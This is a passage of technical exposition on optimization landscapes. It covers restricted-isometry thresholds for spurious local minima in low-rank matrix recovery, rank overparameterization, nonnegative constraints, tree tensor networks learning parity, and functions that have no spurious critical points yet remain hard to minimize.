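where $\mathcal{A}(M)$ is the list of measurements of $M$. The number $r$ is the search rank.

If the measurements give every entry of the matrix, the landscape is benign. Ma proves this for $r = 1$ with the objective $\frac14\|M_* - xx^T\|^2$, where the squared norm of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries. The gradient is $\|x\|^2 x - M_*x$, so a critical point other than the origin is an eigenvector of $M_*$ whose eigenvalue $\lambda$ equals $\|x\|^2$. If $\lambda$ is below the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_1$, the curvature along the top eigenvector is $\lambda - \lambda_1 < 0$. The curvature in that direction is also negative at the origin, where it equals $-\lambda_1$.

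For higher search ranks, the saddles are points that fit only some of the needed eigenvectors. Descent may pass several of these saddles in turn, but it avoids the delay seen in Du and colleagues' chain of saddles because the components for all the missing eigenvectors can grow at the same time.

With fewer measurements, the question is how much $\mathcal{A}$ distorts low-rank matrices. The map $\mathcal{A}$ has the restricted isometry property (RIP) at rank $k$ with constant $\delta$ if, after a suitable rescaling,

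$$(1 - \delta)\|E\|^2 \le \|\mathcal{A}(E)\|^2 \le (1 + \delta)\|E\|^2$$

for every matrix $E$ of rank at most $k$. The condition number $\kappa = (1+\delta)/(1-\delta)$ is the ratio between the two ends of this range. If $\delta$ is small, $f$ is close to the fully observed objective and inherits its landscape.

### A counterexample at the threshold

The first proofs that $f$ has no spurious local minimizers required $\delta < 1/5$, or $\kappa < 3/2$. Zhang, Sojoudi and colleagues (2018), in *How Much Restricted Isometry is Needed In Nonconvex Matrix Recovery?*, asked whether any $\delta < 1$ would do, and answered with an example in which $\delta = 1/2$. The unknown matrix is $2 \times 2$, with a $1$ in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Their three measurements determine it completely, so solving three linear equations would recover it. With search rank 1, the objective works out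 to

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2(x_1^2 - 1)^2 + 8x_1^2x_2^2 + 2x_2^4 - 2x_2^2.$$

Its global minimizers are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, with value $0$. At $(0, 1/\sqrt{2})$ the value is $3/2$, the gradient is zero and the Hessian has eigenvalues $0$ and $8$. Zhang, Sojoudi and colleagues ran stochastic gradient descent 100,000 times from random Gaussian starts, with 1,000 steps per run, and 12.1% of the runs failed.

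The point $(0, 1/\sqrt{2})$ has been called a spurious local minimum, but it is a flat saddle. On the curve where $x_1 = s$ and $x_2^2 = (1 - 4s^2)/2$, the objective equals $3/2 - 6s^4$, so the saddle has order 3. Gradient noise does not push a run off the line $x_1 = 0$, because the gradient from each measurement has no $x_1$ component there.

A slightly worse map turns the saddle into a true trap. Let

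$$\|\mathcal{A}(E)\|^2 = \kappa\|E\|^2 - \frac{\kappa - 1}{2}(E_{11} - E_{22})^2,$$

which has condition number $\kappa$ and reproduces the example when $\kappa = 3$. The point $\big(0, \sqrt{(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)}\big)$ is always critical. Its curvature along $x_2$ is $4(\kappa - 1)$, and its curvature along $x_1$ is

$$\frac{4\kappa(\kappa - 3)}{\kappa + 1}.$$

The point is a strict saddle for $\kappa = 2$, where the second number is about $-2.7$, and a spurious local minimizer for $\kappa = 4$, where that number is $3.2$.

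Zhang, Sojoudi and Lavaei (2019), in *Sharp Restricted Isometry Bounds for the Inexistence of Spurious Local Minima*, proved that $\delta < 1/2$ is the sharp condition for ruling out spurious local minima when $M_*$ has rank 1. Richard Zhang (2021), in *Sharp Global Guarantees for Nonconvex Low-Rank Matrix Recovery in the Overparameterized Regime*, extended this to every rank, when the search rank equals the true rank. The proof works by finding the counterexample with the smallest $\delta$. For a given point $X$ and a given solution, the gradient and Hessian conditions are linear in $\mathcal{A}^T\mathcal{A}$, so finding the map with the smallest $\delta$ that makes $X$ a second-order point is a convex problem. The smallest value over all points and solutions is $1/2$, so no counterexample exists below $1/2$.

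The limit of 3 on the condition number is demanding, since Zhang, Sojoudi and colleagues put the condition numbers of measurement maps in real applications mostly between 100 and 10,000. But a spurious minimizer does not always cause failures. In one of their experiments, stochastic gradient descent succeeded in every run although they had built a spurious minimizer into the objective. In another, it failed in 59 of 1,000 runs.

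### Raising the search rank

If the search rank $r$ is larger than the true rank $r_*$, the landscape tolerates more distortion. McRae and Zhang (2026), in *Sharp recovery and landscape guarantees for the nonconvex matrix LASSO*, prove the sharpest current threshold,

$$\delta < \frac{1}{1 + \sqrt{r_*/r}}, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \kappa < 1 + 2\sqrt{r/r_*},$$

where the RIP must hold at rank $r + r_*$. Their theorem also covers rectangular matrices and noisy measurements. When the noise is zero and the objective has no penalty term, every second-order point recovers $M_*$ exactly.

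| Search rank divided by true rank | Largest $\delta$ | Largest $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 7 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 21 |

Richard Zhang tested this on a $4 \times 4$ version of the example with $\delta = 1/2$. Stochastic gradient descent failed in 11 of 100 runs with search rank 1 and in none with search rank 2. But the required search rank grows quadratically with the condition number $\kappa$. *Improved Global Guarantees for the Nonconvex Burer–Monteiro Factorization via Rank Overparameterization* (2022) gives the same condition as $r > \frac14(\kappa - 1)^2 r_*$. For a condition number of 100, the search rank $r$ would have to be about 2,450 times the true rank $r_*$.

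A higher search rank can also create spurious minimizers. McRae and Zhang use a map that measures one particular matrix $G$ only weakly:

$$\|\mathcal{A}(E)\|^2 = \|E\|^2 - \big(1 - \tfrac{1}{\kappa}\big)\langle G, E \rangle^2, \qquad \|G\| = 1.$$

The matrix $G$ has high rank, so a low-rank matrix overlaps with it only partly and is distorted less. The next table applies the formula to a true rank of 1, a matrix $G$ of rank 5 and $\kappa = 6$.

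| Search rank | Condition number at rank $r + 1$ | Largest allowed | Spurious local minimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.09 | 3 | no |
| 2 | 2.67 | 3.83 | no |
| 3 | 3.69 | 4.46 | no |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | yes |

They saw something similar with random measurements. For a $50 \times 51$ matrix of rank 2 and 475 Gaussian measurements, descent recovered the matrix with search rank 2, failed on some instances with slightly larger search ranks, and succeeded again with still larger ones. They leave the explanation open.

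Convex methods tolerate more distortion. They minimize over the whole matrix, with a penalty or constraint on the sum of its singular values, and can recover $M_*$ whenever $\delta < 1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ at rank $2r_*$. For $\delta$ between $0.5$ and $0.71$, a convex method succeeds where the factored objective may have a spurious local minimizer. Richard Zhang (2026) shows in *Sharp Restricted Isometry Thresholds for Global Minima of Rank-Restricted Matrix LASSO* that, with a suitable penalty, the global minimizers of the factored objective are accurate under the same threshold as the convex method for every search rank, though a high search rank may make them harder to find.

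### A constraint that brings the traps back

In clustering and image analysis, the entries of $X$ often have to be nonnegative. This small change destroys the guarantee. Richard Zhang (2025), in *Nonnegative Low-rank Matrix Recovery Can Have Spurious Local Minima*, proves that for every $\delta > 0$, however small, there are instances with a spurious local minimizer, whatever the search rank. His construction for two unknowns and the solution $(1, 0)$ gives

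$$f(u_1, u_2) = \tfrac12\big((u_1^2 - 1)^2 + 2u_1^2u_2^2 + u_2^4\big) - \alpha^2(1 - u_1^2)(u_2^2 - 2\eta\,u_1u_2),$$

with small positive numbers $\alpha$ and $\eta$. At $(0, \alpha)$ the slope along $u_2$ is zero and the curvature is $4\alpha^2$. The slope along $u_1$ is $2\eta\alpha^3$, which is positive. Since $u_1$ cannot go below zero, every small permitted move raises the objective. For $\alpha = \eta = 0.1$, the constant $\delta$ is only about $0.01$.

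Without the constraint, descent would leave this point by making $u_1$ negative, which is the side where the equally good solution $(-1, 0)$ lies. The constraint excludes both that symmetric solution and the descent direction.

With complete measurements, the nonnegative problem is benign if $M_*$ has rank 1 but can have spurious minimizers at any higher rank. Zhang's rank-2 example amounts to sorting points into two perfectly separated clusters, one with a single member. Criscitiello found that the problem of locating sensors from the distances between them also has spurious local minimizers in general, and gave a memory-efficient relaxation that removes them.

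### Tree tensor networks and parity

An objective can have no spurious local minimizers and still be hard to minimize. Furman and colleagues show this with tree tensor networks. Each node holds a table of adjustable numbers, which it uses to combine its children's vectors into one output vector. The output is linear in each child's vector separately, as $xy$ is linear in $x$ and in $y$. If the tree is a chain, the network is a deep linear network.

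Branching lets these networks compute logic. If the vector $(1,0)$ stands for the bit 0 and $(0,1)$ for the bit 1, a table of zeros and ones can represent any two-input gate. A tree of $n - 1$ exclusive-or gates computes the parity of $n$ bits (whether an odd number of them are 1).

The benign result applies to minimum-norm points, where no other setting of the tables gives the same output with a smaller sum of squares. Gradient flow that starts at a minimum-norm point passes only through minimum-norm points. If the network can represent the target, every local minimizer among them is global.

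The proof builds a way down from any other minimum-norm point. Some connected group of $N$ nodes there has unused capacity. Changing all $N$ tables together, each by an amount proportional to $t$, makes every partial effect cancel, and the output changes by exactly $t^N U$ for some tensor $U$. If $R$ is the output minus the target, half the squared error changes by

$$t^N \langle R, U \rangle + \tfrac12 t^{2N}\|U\|^2.$$

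Choosing $U$ so that $\langle R, U \rangle$ is negative, as in the proof, makes the error fall for small $t$, so the point is not a local minimizer. But if $N$ is large, the error falls extremely slowly at first.

The hardness result concerns learning the parity of an unknown subset of $n$ bits. Kearns proved that no algorithm can learn parities in polynomial time from approximate averages over the data, and full-batch gradient descent uses only such averages. Different parities are uncorrelated over random inputs, so the squares of a bounded function's correlations with all $2^n$ of them add up to at most 1. The typical correlation is therefore at most about $2^{-n/2}$, which is $2 \times 10^{-10}$ for 64 bits, so the gradient hardly depends on which parity is the target. The same argument applies to ordinary neural networks, which can also represent every parity.

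Furman and colleagues also found a very flat saddle for the parity of all $n$ bits, where $n$ is a power of two. When every table entry is $\tfrac12$, the network gives "odd" and "even" the same score for every input. This saddle has order at least $n/2$, because the loss can only fall if the output correlates with parity. Each of the $n/2$ bottom nodes reads two bits, so if one of them keeps its old table, the output does not depend on those bits and has zero correlation with parity. If the root keeps its table, the scores for "odd" and "even" stay equal. At least $n/2 + 1$ tables must therefore change together. For 64 bits, the loss at distance $0.1$ from the saddle is lower by at most a constant times $10^{-33}$.

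Furman and colleagues suggest that such saddles make hard targets slow to learn, but have not proved it. Their result concerns a saddle for one known target, whereas Kearns's theorem concerns an unknown member of a large class. They also do not show that descent from a typical start comes near the saddle, or how long it would stay there. The suggestion is plausible because both results rely on parity being uncorrelated with any function that ignores one of its inputs.

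The absence of spurious local minimizers also depends on the result's assumptions. They can appear if the parameters are not minimum-norm, if the network cannot represent the target, or if the network's connections form a ring.

### No spurious critical points, and still hard

Ahmadi and Hall go further with a function that has neither spurious local minimizers nor saddles. Take quadratic equations $q_1(x) = 0, \dots, q_s(x) = 0$ that have a solution, and let

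$$f(x, w) = e^w\,g(x), \qquad g(x) = \sum_i q_i(x)^2.$$

The derivative with respect to $w$ is $e^w g(x)$, which is $f$ itself. So at any critical point $f$ is zero, its global minimum, and $x$ solves all the equations. Such equations can encode a clique hidden in a random graph or a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. A polynomial-time algorithm that finds exact critical points of these functions would refute the planted clique conjecture and prove PPAD = P.

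Ahmadi and Hall present this as evidence against the belief that functions without spurious local minimizers are easy to minimize. But the hardness disappears if a small gradient or a nearly optimal value is enough. For any fixed $x$, the value and the gradient are $e^w$ times constants, so lowering $w$ makes both as small as desired, even if $x$ is far from a solution. At $w = -20$ they are about 500 million times smaller than at $w = 0$.

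Gradient descent can follow the same route. Take one variable and

$$g(x) = (x^2 - 1)^2 + 0.1(x - 1)^2,$$

whose only zero is $x = 1$. It has a spurious local minimizer at $x \approx -0.947$, where $g \approx 0.39$. Gradient flow on $f$ from that $x$ and $w = 0$ leaves $x$ where it is and lowers $w$, so that after time $t$

$$f = \frac{0.39}{1 + 0.39\,t}.$$

At $t = 1000$ the value and the gradient length are both about $0.001$, and $w$ is about $-6$. The value tends to the global minimum of $0$, but $x$ never moves toward $1$. The point is almost critical but still $1.95$ away from the nearest global minimizer, so $f$ violates Ma's condition.

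The problem remains hard if closeness is measured by distance to an exact critical point, because one can read the clique from the signs of any $x$ within distance less than $1$ of a solution to the clique equations.
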